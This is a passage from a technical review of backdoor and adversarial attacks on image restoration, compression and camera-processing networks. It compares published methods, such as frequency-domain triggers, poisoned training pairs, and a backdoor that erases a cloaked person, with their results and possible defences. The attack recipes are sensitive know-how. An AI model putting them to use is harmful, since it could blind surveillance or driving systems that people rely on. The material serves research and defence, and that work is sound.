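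The researchers trained two networks, MASA-SR and TTSR, on the 11,871 pairs of the CUFED dataset, with a poisoning rate of 20% in the main experiment. They tried six triggers from the classifier literature. The table gives results for three of them on CUFED5, a test set of 126 images. The "clean" results compare normal outputs with the ground truth, and the "target" results compare triggered outputs with the attacker's picture.

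| Network | Trigger | Clean, PSNR / SSIM | Target, PSNR / SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASA-SR | None (clean network) | 25.85 / 0.774 | – |
| MASA-SR | Filter | 25.02 / 0.736 | 30.76 / 0.955 |
| MASA-SR | Reflection | 24.54 / 0.713 | 28.20 / 0.891 |
| MASA-SR | Colour shift | 23.28 / 0.640 | 9.35 / 0.064 |
| TTSR | None (clean network) | 25.65 / 0.764 | – |
| TTSR | Filter | 23.71 / 0.698 | 13.06 / 0.088 |
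| TTSR | Reflection | 23.87 / 0.702 | 16.30 / 0.400 |
| TTSR | Colour shift | 23.96 / 0.703 | 13.00 / 0.090 |

On MASA-SR, the filter works well. The colour shift fails, probably because MASA-SR's training randomly changes the brightness and colour of its images, which teaches the network to ignore such shifts. On TTSR, none of the six triggers brings the output close to the target. Even the best one, the reflection, leaves a typical error of about 39 levels. The poisoning still lowers TTSR's performance on clean images by about 2 dB, so the attacker damages the network without getting a usable backdoor. *BadRefSR*'s conclusion that most triggers successfully compromised the model is true only of MASA-SR.

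A backdoor that stays hidden on one test set can be noticeable on another. When the trigger is a slight warping of the reference image, MASA-SR's score on clean inputs falls by only about 1 dB on CUFED5, but it drops from 29.10 to 15.38 dB on Manga109, a set of comic pages. Each comic page served as its own reference, which is unlike the training data, and the network may have treated some clean references as warped ones.

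The researchers also varied the poisoning rate on MASA-SR from 10% to 40%. They consider 10% enough, although some triggered images failed to produce the target at the lower rates. Higher rates made the attack more reliable but worsened the restoration of clean images.

An attacker who controls the reference at run time may not need a backdoor. Dai and Jiang changed the reference by at most 8 levels per pixel and left the networks untouched. On CUFED5, this lowered the output's PSNR by 10.6 dB for a network called DATSR and by 3.6 dB for TTSR. The attack requires full knowledge of the network and only degrades the output, whereas the backdoor on MASA-SR produces a picture the attacker chose. Dai and Jiang think TTSR and MASA-SR are less affected because they shrink the reference first, which smooths away fine disturbances. If so, *BadRefSR* tested two networks that are less sensitive to the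 reference than newer ones.

### Hiding a trigger in an image's frequencies

A Fourier transform represents a picture as a sum of waves of brightness. Long waves describe gradual changes, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and short ones describe fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, so the phases largely determine where things are in the picture. If the attacker changes only the amplitudes of the long waves, outlines stay in place and the shading shifts slightly over broad areas, with no visible patch or seam.

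Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, built a trigger on this principle for medical images. They take the amplitudes $A_x$ of the image and $A_t$ of a chosen trigger picture, and mix them among the long waves only:

$$A'=(1-\alpha)A_x+\alpha A_t$$

They then recombine the blended amplitudes with the image's original phases. With $\alpha=0.15$, a wave with amplitude 100 in the image and 40 in the trigger picture ends up at 91. Their setting leaves waves shorter than about ten pixels unchanged. *SFIBA* (2025), a later paper on attacking classifiers, warns that overlaying a trigger on the whole amplitude spectrum would make the trigger much easier to notice.

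Feng and colleagues wanted a trigger that also works when a network must produce an output for every pixel, as in outlining a tumour. Patches and distortions can destroy the local content that such a network needs. Restoration networks also work pixel by pixel, so the approach is attractive for attacking them too.

Song and colleagues adapted Feng and colleagues' method to face restoration in *AS-FIBA*, the attack with the blurred target. They were unsure whether the trigger belongs in the low or high frequencies, so they used a neural network to set the balance for each face. The network splits both the face and the trigger picture into high- and low-frequency features with learned filters, weights the trigger's features according to the face, and adds them to the face's features. Unlike the original method, *AS-FIBA* has no explicit step that preserves the phases.

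The trigger generator has to learn to make the trigger invisible. One part of its training loss keeps the triggered face close to the original, and another requires a second network to recover the trigger picture from the difference between the two. The method comes from steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures. Training doesn't use the restoration network under attack, so the attacker can train the generator once and use it on any face restoration network.

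The generator put most of the change into the low frequencies, where the squared difference between clean and triggered faces was 35.5, compared with 0.59 in the high frequencies. Feng and colleagues' hand-made trigger produced a squared difference of 312.2 in the low frequencies, nearly nine times as large.

Song and colleagues claim that their trigger is also harder to see than ISSBA, the older image-specific trigger, but their measurements don't support this. When they compared degraded faces with the sharp originals, the PSNR was 22.21 dB without a trigger, 22.19 dB with ISSBA and 21.99 dB with theirs. ISSBA also did better than their trigger on SSIM and LPIPS. All three PSNR values are low because the faces are already degraded, which also makes a faint trigger easy to hide.

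The restoration networks were trained on FFHQ, a large collection of portraits. The attack's success rate varied between sets of test photographs much more than the averages show. GPEN mostly resisted the attack, but it succeeded on 56% of the photographs in one set and 0.1% in another. In one network, CodeFormer, the backdoor also affected normal use. For 17% to 20% of clean faces, CodeFormer's output was closer to the blurred copy than to a proper restoration, which a user would probably notice.

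### What someone checking the dataset would see

In Song and colleagues' attack, the attacker trains the restoration network and does not publish a dataset. For comparison, the last column of the table shows how their poisoned pairs would look if someone published them.

| | *BadSR* | *BadRefSR* | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Low-resolution image with a faint disturbance | Normal low-resolution image; reference with a filter, patch or other trigger | Degraded face with a faint trigger |
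| Ground truth | Same scene, off by about 9 levels per pixel | The same unrelated picture every time | Blurred copy of the face |
| Share poisoned | 10% in the main tests | 20% in the main test | None set; the triggered faces have a loss weight of 12.5% |
| Attacker controls | Dataset | Dataset | Whole training run |

*BadRefSR*'s poison would be the easiest to find. At a rate of 20%, about 2,370 of the 11,871 examples share the same ground truth, so any search for duplicate files would find them. The researchers only tried to hide the trigger from people who look at the reference when the network is in use. The blurred faces would also stand out, because the other ground truths in a face restoration set are sharp portraits. A program that ranks files by sharpness would put the blurred ones at the bottom.

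A person who sees *BadSR*'s poisoned pairs one at a time, without the originals, might well miss the changes, but a simple program should do better. The low-resolution image in a pair is normally a shrunken copy of the high-resolution one, so the program can repeat the shrinking and compare the results. If it uses the same shrinking method, a clean pair should match almost exactly, while a poisoned pair shows differences caused by the trigger and the altered ground truth. *BadSR* does not consider this check.

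A developer could also discard the supplied low-resolution images and make new ones, which would defeat both data-only attacks. *BadSR*'s trigger would disappear with the files that contain it. With *BadRefSR*, the new low-resolution image would be a small version of the attacker's picture, so the network would never train on an ordinary scene paired with the false output.

There is also some doubt about whether the experiments kept to data-only conditions. Ordinary training on a dataset with poisoning rate $\rho$ minimises

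$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\rho\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{poisoned}},$$

where each loss is an average over its own pairs. At 10%, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the same as those Jiang and colleagues set by hand. *BadSR*'s formulas contain adjustable weights in these places, which an attacker without access to the training could not choose, and the paper doesn't give their values. *BadRefSR* adds the two losses with equal weight. If the researchers averaged each loss separately, the poisoned fifth of the data counted as much as the clean four fifths, and the attack would be weaker in ordinary training.

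In principle, an attacker could use Song and colleagues' method to build a poisoned dataset by mixing triggered and decoy faces in the right proportions. But this too would fail if the developers made their own degraded copies of the sharp portraits, as they often do. An attacker who supplies the finished network faces none of these obstacles and may not even need a trigger. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026) trains super-resolution networks whose outputs make a classifier misjudge one chosen class of objects.

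The shrinking check works only because the high-resolution image in a super-resolution pair determines the low-resolution one. Real pairs of rainy and dry or blurred and sharp photographs aren't related this way. A program can't compute from a dry photograph the rain that fell on a particular day, for example. A nearly correct ground truth would be much harder to detect in such pairs, but *BadSR*'s method remains untested on them.

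## How does a restored image mislead a detector that was never attacked?

Most backdoors described so far produce a visibly wrong picture. Jiang and colleagues also designed an attack whose output should look like an ordinary restored photograph. The backdoor is in the denoiser, but the errors occur in a classifier or detector that the attacker never had access to.

### The correct picture plus a faint pattern

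The attacker first needs a pattern that disturbs classifiers, and makes it on a surrogate model. Jiang and colleagues used ResNet152, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of a collection called ImageNet. The pattern $u$ starts out blank. The procedure takes an ordinary picture $X_i$, adds $u$, and checks whether the surrogate $C$ gives a different answer. If it doesn't, the procedure looks for the smallest extra change that would tip the picture into another category:

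$$\Delta u=\arg\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(X_i+u+r)\neq C(X_i)$$

It adds this change to $u$, clips any pixel value beyond a fixed limit, and moves on to the next picture. After it has processed a small set of pictures, $u$ is a universal adversarial perturbation against the surrogate.

The backdoor target is then the correct picture with this pattern added:

$$Y_b=Y_n+u$$

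The training is the same as for the bug, with one loss for clean images and one for triggered images. When the trigger appears, the denoiser removes the grain and adds $u$, and the downstream classifier often misclassifies the resulting image.

The trigger is a faint pattern in the noisy input, and the attacker fits it to the denoiser. The pattern $u$ is also faint, but it appears only in the restored picture, and the attacker fits it to the surrogate classifier. If the attacker added $u$ directly to the camera picture, the denoiser might remove it along with other faint disturbances. The backdoor avoids this by making the denoiser add $u$ to its own output.

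This target should be easier to learn than the bug in one respect. A denoiser that ignored the trigger would already be nearly right, because its output would differ from the target only by $u$, so the two losses are less likely to conflict. But this also hurts the attacker, because reproducing $u$ lowers the training loss only a little. If $u$ shifts every pixel by 10 levels, leaving it out adds a squared error of 100 per pixel, only about twice the error that the best denoisers in Gao and colleagues' comparison leave anyway. The network can also add $u$ without interpreting the scene, because $u$ is the same for every picture.

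It is uncertain whether a person would notice anything. Jiang and colleagues measure how visible the trigger is in the input, but they give no limit for $u$ and do not measure how visible it is in the restored picture.

### Why the pattern works on other models

Jiang and colleagues state that universal perturbations transfer between models, but they do not explain why. The usual explanation is that models trained on similar images for the same task rely on similar features, so a pattern that disturbs those features in one model also disturbs them in another.

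A simplified calculation shows how little similarity this takes. Let $m(x)$ be a classifier's score for the correct category minus its highest score for any other, so that the classifier errs when $m(x)$ falls below zero. A faint pattern changes this margin by roughly

$$m(x+u)-m(x)\approx\nabla m(x)\cdot u.$$

The attacker chooses $u$ to make this strongly negative on the surrogate. On another classifier, with margin $m'$, the change is $\nabla m'(x)\cdot u$, which depends on how closely the two classifiers' gradients align. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two unrelated directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.003. If the gradients were unrelated, $u$ would affect the second classifier no more than random noise of the same strength. If they had a cosine of 0.1, a pattern aligned with the surrogate's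 gradient would have nearly 40 times the effect of random noise.

A universal pattern probably transfers better than one made for a single picture, because it has to work on many pictures and so can't depend much on how one model happens to respond to one of them. Real networks are not linear, though, and Jiang and colleagues did not measure how well their models' gradients align.

Their results only partly fit this account. They made $u$ on ResNet152 and tested it on three other classifiers. VGG19, which has a different design, had the highest error rate of the three. ResNet50 had the lowest, though one might expect it to be the most vulnerable because it is a smaller network of the same design as ResNet152. Perhaps VGG19's margins are smaller, so a weaker push is enough.

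These tests also favored the attacker because the surrogate and the target classifiers were all standard convolutional networks trained for ImageNet's categories. A car maker's own classifier, trained on private street scenes, would be a harder test of transfer.

### How many of the errors does the backdoor cause?

The table gives the ImageNet results for the DPIR denoiser, in percent. The last column subtracts the share of clean images that the classifier misclassifies after they pass through the backdoored denoiser.

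| Classifier | Accuracy behind clean denoiser | Accuracy behind backdoored denoiser | Attack success | Success minus clean errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.08 | 71.48 | 72.48 | 43.96 |
| VGG19 | 65.32 | 65.42 | 85.90 | 51.32 |
| MobileNetV2 | 64.40 | 64.68 | 74.90 | 39.58 |

On clean images, the backdoor barely changes classification accuracy. Across all 15 combinations of five denoisers and three classifiers, the largest loss was 1.42 percentage points, and accuracy rose slightly in three.

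The success rates need more care, because ResNet50 misclassifies about 28% of clean images even without a backdoor. Whether these count as successes depends on the definition. Jiang and colleagues state the attacker's goal as

$$C(F(X_b))\neq C(Y_n),$$

which compares the classifier's answer on the restored triggered image with its own answer on the noise-free picture. The true label plays no part. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a fox both times, the attack has failed on that picture. But if the answer changes merely because the denoising was imperfect, the picture counts as a success, and this would sometimes happen without any trigger. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often it does on clean images, so there is no baseline to subtract.

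They also don't repeat the definition when they describe their measurements. If they compared the answers with the true labels, 28.52% of clean images would already count as attack successes for ResNet50, and the trigger would add about 44 points, as in the last column. That would still be a serious failure, since ResNet50's accuracy would drop from 71% to 28%.

Every percentage in the classification results is a multiple of 0.02, as one would expect from a test on 5,000 pictures. The success rates are also multiples of 0.02, so Jiang and colleagues apparently calculated them over all the pictures, including those the classifier got wrong.

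Jiang and colleagues also do not report a control test that passes triggered images through a clean denoiser. The trigger might cause some errors even in that case, because a disturbance of up to 15 levels could leave traces in the output.

Indirect evidence suggests that such traces are not the main cause. The attacker fits a different trigger to each denoiser but keeps $u$ the same, so if traces of the trigger caused the errors, the success rates should vary between denoisers. Across the five denoisers, the rates range only from 72.48% to 72.82% for ResNet50 and from 74.74% to 75.56% for MobileNetV2, though they vary more for VGG19, from 80.72% to 85.90%. The near-constant rates suggest that $u$ causes most of the errors and that all the denoisers reproduce it well, but running the triggered images through a clean denoiser would have been a much better test.

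### False objects in Pascal VOC

Jiang and colleagues used an existing method to make a pattern that causes a detector to report objects that aren't there. They made the pattern using one version of YOLOv3, which finds and labels the objects in a picture in one pass, as a surrogate. They tested three other versions on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. The versions differ in their backbone, the part that extracts features from the picture.

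The table shows mean average precision (mAP) as a percentage. This score rises when a detector finds the real objects and falls when it reports false ones. Each pair of numbers is for clean images, first passed through a clean denoiser and then through the backdoored one instead.

| Denoiser | MobileNetv2, mAP | Attack success | Darknet53, mAP | Attack success | EfficientNet, mAP | Attack success |
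|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIR | 68.21 / 66.94 | 81.17 | 78.05 / 76.31 | 78.45 | 76.01 / 73.42 | 68.02 |
| SCUNet | 69.55 / 67.87 | 80.58 | 79.64 / 76.01 | 77.06 | 75.85 / 72.07 | 70.34 |
| MPRNet | 70.84 / 70.98 | 84.10 | 80.01 / 79.50 | 80.77 | 78.34 / 77.51 | 69.31 |
| MIRNet | 71.11 / 69.73 | 87.24 | 82.00 / 80.21 | 83.61 | 79.08 / 78.24 | 72.12 |
| ESRGAN | 70.05 / 71.84 | 83.75 | 81.23 / 83.43 | 81.61 | 78.99 / 81.63 | 70.20 |

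All three detectors scored 1.8 to 2.6 points higher on clean images processed by the backdoored ESRGAN denoiser than on those processed by the clean one. There is no obvious reason for a backdoor to improve detection, so the gain probably reflects ordinary variation between training runs. If runs vary this much, the 3.8-point drop for SCUNet with EfficientNet is weak evidence that the backdoor harms detection on clean images.

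The pattern transferred best to the MobileNetv2 version, whose backbone is most closely related to the surrogate's MobileNetv1. This fits the shared-features explanation better than the ImageNet results did. But all four detectors are versions of YOLOv3, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pattern would work on other types of detector.

Attack success is less clearly defined here than for classifiers. The formula requires only that the detector's output on the restored triggered image differ from its output on the noise-free picture. Taken literally, this would count a one-pixel shift in a box as a success. Jiang and colleagues must have used some rule for deciding when two sets of detections differ, but they do not describe it. They also don't report the number of false objects per picture, their confidence scores, or whether the detector still found the real objects.

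The results therefore don't show that this backdoor can hide a real object. Jiang and colleagues found that detectors trained to resist adversarial examples made fewer of these errors but still made many.

### Downstream errors as a side effect

*BadSR*, which attacks super-resolution through a poisoned dataset, affects downstream models less directly. The attacker alters the ground truths to carry the features of an unrelated target image, without using a classifier or detector to design them. The researchers still passed the enlarged pictures to three classifiers on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and to the same three YOLOv3 detectors on Pascal VOC.

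They counted any misclassification or failure to detect objects correctly as a success. The attack succeeded on 67% to 79% of triggered images for classification and 62% to 70% for detection, depending on the super-resolution network and the downstream model. One of the classifiers, ViT-B, is a transformer, a type of network that Jiang and colleagues did not test. It was slightly less vulnerable than the two convolutional networks in every case, by at most 3.1 percentage points.

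Natural errors explain only a small part of the classification results. With the EDSR network, a ResNet-50 classifier misclassified about 11% of clean images and 79% of triggered ones. But without a test of triggered images on a clean network, these results can't separate the backdoor's effect from that of an ordinary adversarial example.

The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers prepared the CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. Shrinking them fourfold, as in the main experiments, would leave them 8 pixels wide, and an accuracy near 90% would then be remarkable. If the researchers enlarged the originals instead, the test had no ground truth for the restored images.

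On clean images, the backdoor hardly changed PSNR, a standard measure of image quality, but it lowered classification accuracy in all 15 combinations of networks, by 1.4 to 4.3 points, and detection mAP in all 15, by 1.4 to 2.1 points. A developer who ran the whole chain on clean images might notice the drop if they had a network without the backdoor for comparison.

### Turning cars into road in a compressed picture

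A neural network can also compress images in place of a standard format such as JPEG. Its encoder turns the picture into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from that code. As with a restoration network, a downstream model can then analyse the output picture. Yu, Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in two such networks in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger* (2023), a year before Jiang and colleagues' work on denoisers.

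Yu and colleagues assume that the attacker has the trained compression network, retrains its encoder on public pictures, and gives the altered encoder to the victim, leaving the decoder unchanged. Poisoning the training data is of little use here, because a compression network's ground truth is its own input.

A small network adds a very faint trigger to the picture's frequency content, block by block. The attacker trains this network together with the encoder, aiming to keep the change to about 1.3 brightness levels per pixel (a PSNR of 46 dB).

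For their downstream attack, Yu and colleagues chose semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel by what it shows. They wanted the segmentation model to label cars as road. The loss for this has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(x_p)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\eta(g(x)),\,g(f(x_p))\big)$$

Here $x$ is a clean picture, $x_p$ is the same picture with the trigger, $f$ is the compression network and $g$ is a trained segmentation model. The ordinary compression loss $\mathcal{L}$ combines the length of the code with the pixel error, so the first two terms keep both versions of the picture close to the original. The last term uses the cross-entropy CE, which measures how far a model's predictions are from a set of labels. The labels $\eta(g(x))$ are the segmentation model's own predictions for the clean picture, with "car" changed to "road". The weights were $\alpha=0.1$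 and $\beta=0.2$.

Jiang and colleagues choose the misleading pattern before training the denoiser and use the same one for every picture. Here, the attacker instead specifies only the wrong labels, and training determines how the decoded picture must change to produce them. The change can follow the outlines of the cars.

Yu and colleagues trained against a DeepLabV3+ segmentation model with a ResNet50 backbone and tested on one with a WideResNet38 backbone. The test pictures were 500 street scenes from Cityscapes, a collection recorded from cars. Of the pixels that the model labelled as car without the trigger, they measured the share that it labelled as road with the trigger. This excludes cars the model would have missed anyway, which avoids the baseline problem in Jiang and colleagues' results. The table compares their trigger with LIRA, an older method they adapted for this task. Quality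 1 is the strongest compression.

| Compression quality | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, car pixels labelled as road (%) | 76.4 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 66.6 | 64.9 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| LIRA, car pixels labelled as road (%) | 6.0 | 79.6 | 67.7 | 65.6 | 65.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 |

Most of the advantage over LIRA comes from the lowest quality. Without it, the averages are 70.6% and 67.0%. The attack gets weaker at higher qualities, probably because the compression loss puts more weight on pixel error, about 27 times as much at quality 6 as at quality 1, which leaves less room for a misleading change.

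The decoded pictures with and without the trigger differed by about 2 levels per pixel on average, which few people would notice. But the attacker puts the trigger only on the cars, so the change is probably concentrated there. If cars filled a tenth of a picture and contained all the change, the typical difference on them would be about 7 levels.

This result is closer to a dangerous failure than the false objects in Pascal VOC, because the model misses real cars. A person looking at the decoded picture would still see them, however, and unlike attacks that erase people, this one does not remove anything from the image. The results are also measured in pixels rather than whole cars. A segmentation model that labels 70% of a car's pixels as road may still label the rest as car, and a driving system might respond to that part. Yu and colleagues do not report how many cars disappeared entirely.

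The trigger would also take some work to use, because the attacker has to find the cars in each picture before placing it. In the experiments, a segmentation model found them. On a moving vehicle, the attacker would need to run such a model on every frame and alter the image data before compression.

Yu and colleagues put four backdoors in a single encoder, each with its own trigger. The first trigger made the code about 35 times as long as that of a clean picture, and the second reduced the decoded picture to a PSNR of 5 dB. The third turned 78.2% of car pixels into road, and the fourth turned 95.3% of vegetation pixels into building. On clean images, the PSNR fell only from 31.08 to 30.85 dB.

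The trigger also has a harmless use, hiding a person's identity from face recognition. In a test on 100 pairs of faces, recognition accuracy fell from over 90% to an average of 28.3%.

The later journal version, *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tries to make the attack on segmentation transfer better by shifting the classification boundary in the training loss. In terms of the margin $m$, this presumably pushes the surrogate well past the point where its prediction changes, so that another model with a slightly different boundary also makes the wrong prediction. The researchers tested the attack on two street-scene datasets not used in training, CamVid (233 test images) and KITTI (200), and report better transfer to other models and other data.

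### Errors without a trigger

An attacker who wants one kind of object misclassified every time doesn't need a trigger. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a method for this called AdvSR. The training loss again combines restoration quality with the output of a downstream classifier. The target label is correct for most images, but the attacker changes it to "tractor trailer" for images of war planes. The classifier's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the super-resolution network until its images of war planes produce the wrong label.

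Unlike a backdoored network, which misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, an AdvSR network distorts war planes in every input that contains them. The attacker therefore needs no access to the camera or its data once the victim has installed the network. The war plane itself could be called the trigger, but any tester might include one in the test images.

The researchers tested three super-resolution networks by feeding their output to YOLOv11, which they used as a classifier. They retrained the classifier once for five categories and once for 20. "Clean" refers to a network they trained further on restoration quality alone.

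| Network | War planes called tractor trailers, 5 categories (%) | PSNR, 5 categories (dB) | War planes called tractor trailers, 20 categories (%) | PSNR, 20 categories (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN, clean | 4 | 26.59 | 0 | 26.12 |
| SRCNN, AdvSR | 82 | 25.99 | 24 | 23.44 |
| EDSR, clean | 4 | 27.50 | 0 | 26.85 |
| EDSR, AdvSR | 68 | 26.31 | 14 | 20.33 |
| SwinIR, clean | 4 | 27.34 | 0 | 26.05 |
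| SwinIR, AdvSR | 80 | 27.59 | 26 | 20.57 |

With five categories, SwinIR has the most convincing result. It makes the classifier label 80% of war planes as tractor trailers, and its PSNR is no worse than the clean network's. Each percentage comes from only 50 pictures of war planes, so the differences between 68%, 80% and 82% could easily be due to chance.

The attack is much less precise with 20 categories. The classifier mislabels 60% of the war planes that SwinIR restores, but fewer than half of these errors give the intended wrong label. The damage also becomes visible as artefacts and distorted colours, and SSIM falls from 0.84 to 0.48. The researchers suggest that the classifier may be more robust, or that the two losses may be harder to balance because war planes make up only 5% of the training pictures instead of 20%.

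An ordinary test of the whole system would expose even the five-category version. When the AdvSR version of SwinIR processes the images first, the classifier recognises 20% of war planes, compared with 96% when the clean version does. Its average accuracy over the five categories falls from about 98% to 82%. The attack would escape notice only if the buyer judged the super-resolution network by image quality alone, or had no labelled pictures of war planes. An attack that activates only in response to a trigger would avoid detection by this kind of test.

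AdvSR also does not test whether the attack transfers to other classifiers, because the researchers trained each network against the same classifier they tested it on. They tried only one pair of categories and did not check whether the fault persists after further training on clean data.

In a follow-up paper, *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features*, Reid, Duba-Sullivan and Allen (2026) report that the attack now works with more categories, is harder to see and accepts images of any size. They give examples in which YOLOv11 classifies a war plane as a trailer truck with at least 97% confidence, but they give no success rates for the improved version.

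Reid and colleagues also examined which spatial frequencies carry the misleading content. For EDSR and SwinIR, the AdvSR outputs had much more power than clean outputs at the highest frequencies, which carry the finest detail. A pattern is easy to hide there because a super-resolution network adds fine detail to every picture. For SRCNN, the AdvSR outputs had less power than clean ones at most of these frequencies. When Reid and colleagues trained a detection program on outputs from the other two networks, it classed every adversarial SRCNN output as clean.

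## Can a person be erased from the image a camera delivers?

In Yu and colleagues' attack, the segmentation model labelled cars as road, but a person looking at the decoded street scenes could still see them. Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Invisibility Cloak*, removed the object from the image itself. Their backdoored networks erase a person wearing a cloak with a repeating pattern and fill the gap with plausible background. These networks do the work of an image signal processor, which produces the image that everyone else relies on.

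### From sensor readings to a picture

A colour sensor usually measures only red, green or blue at each pixel, and its readings are noisy. An image signal processor turns them into a viewable picture. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists the conventional steps. The processor corrects the sensor's bias, fills in each pixel's missing colours (demosaicing), reduces noise, and compensates for the colour of the light (white balance). It then compresses the brightness range to fit a screen and applies a curve that spaces the values roughly as people perceive them.

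A neural image signal processor replaces some or all of these steps with trained networks. In *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing*, Afifi, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that many recent designs use a single network for the whole conversion, which makes faults hard to trace. Their design uses separate modules for denoising, colour correction, photofinishing (brightness, contrast and colour style), enlargement and fine detail. An engineer could inspect the picture after each module to find the one where a person vanishes, whereas with a single network they could compare only the raw readings and the finished picture.

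The camera maker may not have trained the network. In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) consider black-box modules, such as pretrained ones from third parties, more common than modules the camera's own engineers control. PetaPixel's *A Look at the ‘World’s First’ Full AI-Based Image Signal Processor* (2026) describes the startup Visionary.ai, a supplier that trains a network for each type of sensor within a few hours. Its customers can later update the network over the air. Security cameras with neural noise reduction are already on sale, including two GeoVision models covered by the trade site SecurityInformed.

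Zhu and colleagues assume that the system keeps the finished picture and discards the raw readings. A false picture then reaches the live screen, the recording and every detector, and nobody can check it against the raw readings.

### What the network learns to output

Zhu and colleagues first tried a simpler backdoor, which made a denoiser paste a fixed image around the trigger. It could add a stop sign that wasn't there or hide a real one behind large squares. The squares would look suspicious to a person. A fixed picture of background would too, because the attacker can't know in advance what will be behind the object.

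Their solution was to train the network to work out the background from the surroundings. They start with an ordinary pair, a noisy picture $x$ and its clean version $y$, and paste a photograph of the cloaked person into the noisy one only:

$$x_t=x\odot(1-m)+\tilde t\odot m,\qquad F(x_t)=y$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the cloak is and 0 elsewhere, and $\tilde t$ is the photograph of the cloak with noise added to match the rest of the picture. The ground truth is still the empty scene, so the network learns to extend the surroundings over any area that shows the cloak's pattern. Without the added noise, the network might learn to respond to the lack of noise instead of the pattern, and the attack would fail on a real camera, where the cloak is as noisy as everything else.

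Inpainting programs normally receive a mask that marks the area to fill. A backdoored network has to find the area itself, because the attacker controls the training but not the software that later runs the network. The cloak's pattern therefore repeats, so that every visible piece of fabric identifies the area it covers and the person's build, distance and posture matter less. To add variety, Zhu and colleagues recorded a real person in the cloak from different angles and distances while the person moved to make the cloth fold naturally.

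A network trained on these pairs with an ordinary pixel loss leaves a blur where the person was, because it averages over all the backgrounds that could be there. If the person stands in front of gravel, the blur is a smooth grey patch in the person's shape.

To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues added two losses that apply only to the cloaked area. One compares the features a trained classifier extracts from the output with those it extracts from the real background. The other comes from a second network trained to distinguish real image patches from generated ones, while the backdoored network is trained to generate patches that the second network classifies as real. Outside the cloaked area, the ordinary pixel loss keeps the restoration accurate.

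The added losses make the fill more believable but less accurate. On composite pictures with the Restormer network, they lowered the PSNR of the filled area from 22.9 to 21.8 dB but improved the Fréchet inception distance from 1.49 to 0.67. This distance compares the features of a large set of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. CoModGAN, a dedicated inpainting network with over ten times as many parameters, scored only slightly better, at 0.62, even though it was given the exact mask. The comparison somewhat favours the backdoored network, which had trained on holes shaped like this cloak.

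### Tests with pasted and real cloaks

For the first experiment, which was digital, Zhu and colleagues photographed the cloaked person 52 times, at 5, 10 and 15 metres, and used some of the cut-outs for training and the rest for testing. They trained two architectures, the convolutional U-Net and the transformer Restormer, on denoising, deraining, dehazing and the full conversion from raw readings to a colour picture. So there are published backdoor tests on deraining and dehazing, although the limited search mentioned earlier found none.

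On clean images, the average PSNR of the eight networks fell from 28.8 to 28.2 dB. The largest loss was 1.7 dB, for the U-Net that removes rain, while two of the Restormers improved slightly. Where the cloak had been, the output had a PSNR of 17.3 dB against the true background, which corresponds to a typical error of about 35 brightness levels. This would be a very poor restoration, but the attacker only needs the background to be plausible.

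For the physical test, Zhu and colleagues filmed the person walking through a camera's view. They used 13 clips for training and two for testing, which contained 960 frames with the cloaked person. This experiment covered only denoising. The cloak and the movement were real, but the noise was artificial and Gaussian, and the researchers do not describe running the network inside a camera.

The table shows how often YOLO11X, a recent object detector, found the person. PSNR and LPIPS compare the cloaked area with a photograph of the empty scene.

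| Network | Training | Person detected (%) | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cloak visible) | – | 95.0 | 6.2 | 0.716 |
| U-Net | Pixel loss only | 0.5 | 18.3 | 0.559 |
| U-Net | With added losses | 0.0 | 17.7 | 0.495 |
| Restormer | Pixel loss only | 1.7 | 18.7 | 0.532 |
| Restormer | With added losses | 0.0 | 17.6 | 0.456 |

Even a blurred fill defeats the detector in nearly every frame, so the added losses mainly help deceive human viewers. The zeros are weaker evidence than 960 frames would suggest, because the frames come from two clips and neighbouring frames look almost the same.

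Zhu and colleagues also tested whether human viewers could still find the person. They showed 89 respondents ten grids of nine pictures each and asked them to pick every picture containing a person. The respondents found the cloaked person in 91.5% of the unaltered pictures but marked only 26.8% of the pictures from which a backdoored network had removed him. A guard watching many screens might miss more, since he may not always be looking for people as the respondents were. But the respondents saw only still pictures, and in a video the filled-in area might attract attention if it shimmers or changes as the person walks.

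In a second task, the respondents saw ten of the altered pictures and knew that each contained an invisible person. Over 80% rated the difficulty of finding the person at 3 or higher on a five-point scale. A 3 means "detectable with some effort", so many of them apparently believed they could find the person once they knew to look.

Zhu and colleagues checked for leftover pieces of cloak by calculating an "inpainting rate", which averaged over 96%. The measure counts a pixel as a failure only if it still resembles the cloak and differs from the background. A smudge that resembles neither would pass, so the rate shows that the trigger worked, but not that the fill was convincing.

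### Removing a stop sign with a small patch

A cloak has to cover most of what it hides, which would be awkward on a traffic sign. A variant of the attack instead uses a small coloured square that makes the network remove the whole stop sign it is attached to. The training pictures also included signs without the square, which appeared in both the noisy and the clean version of each picture so that the network would leave ordinary signs alone.

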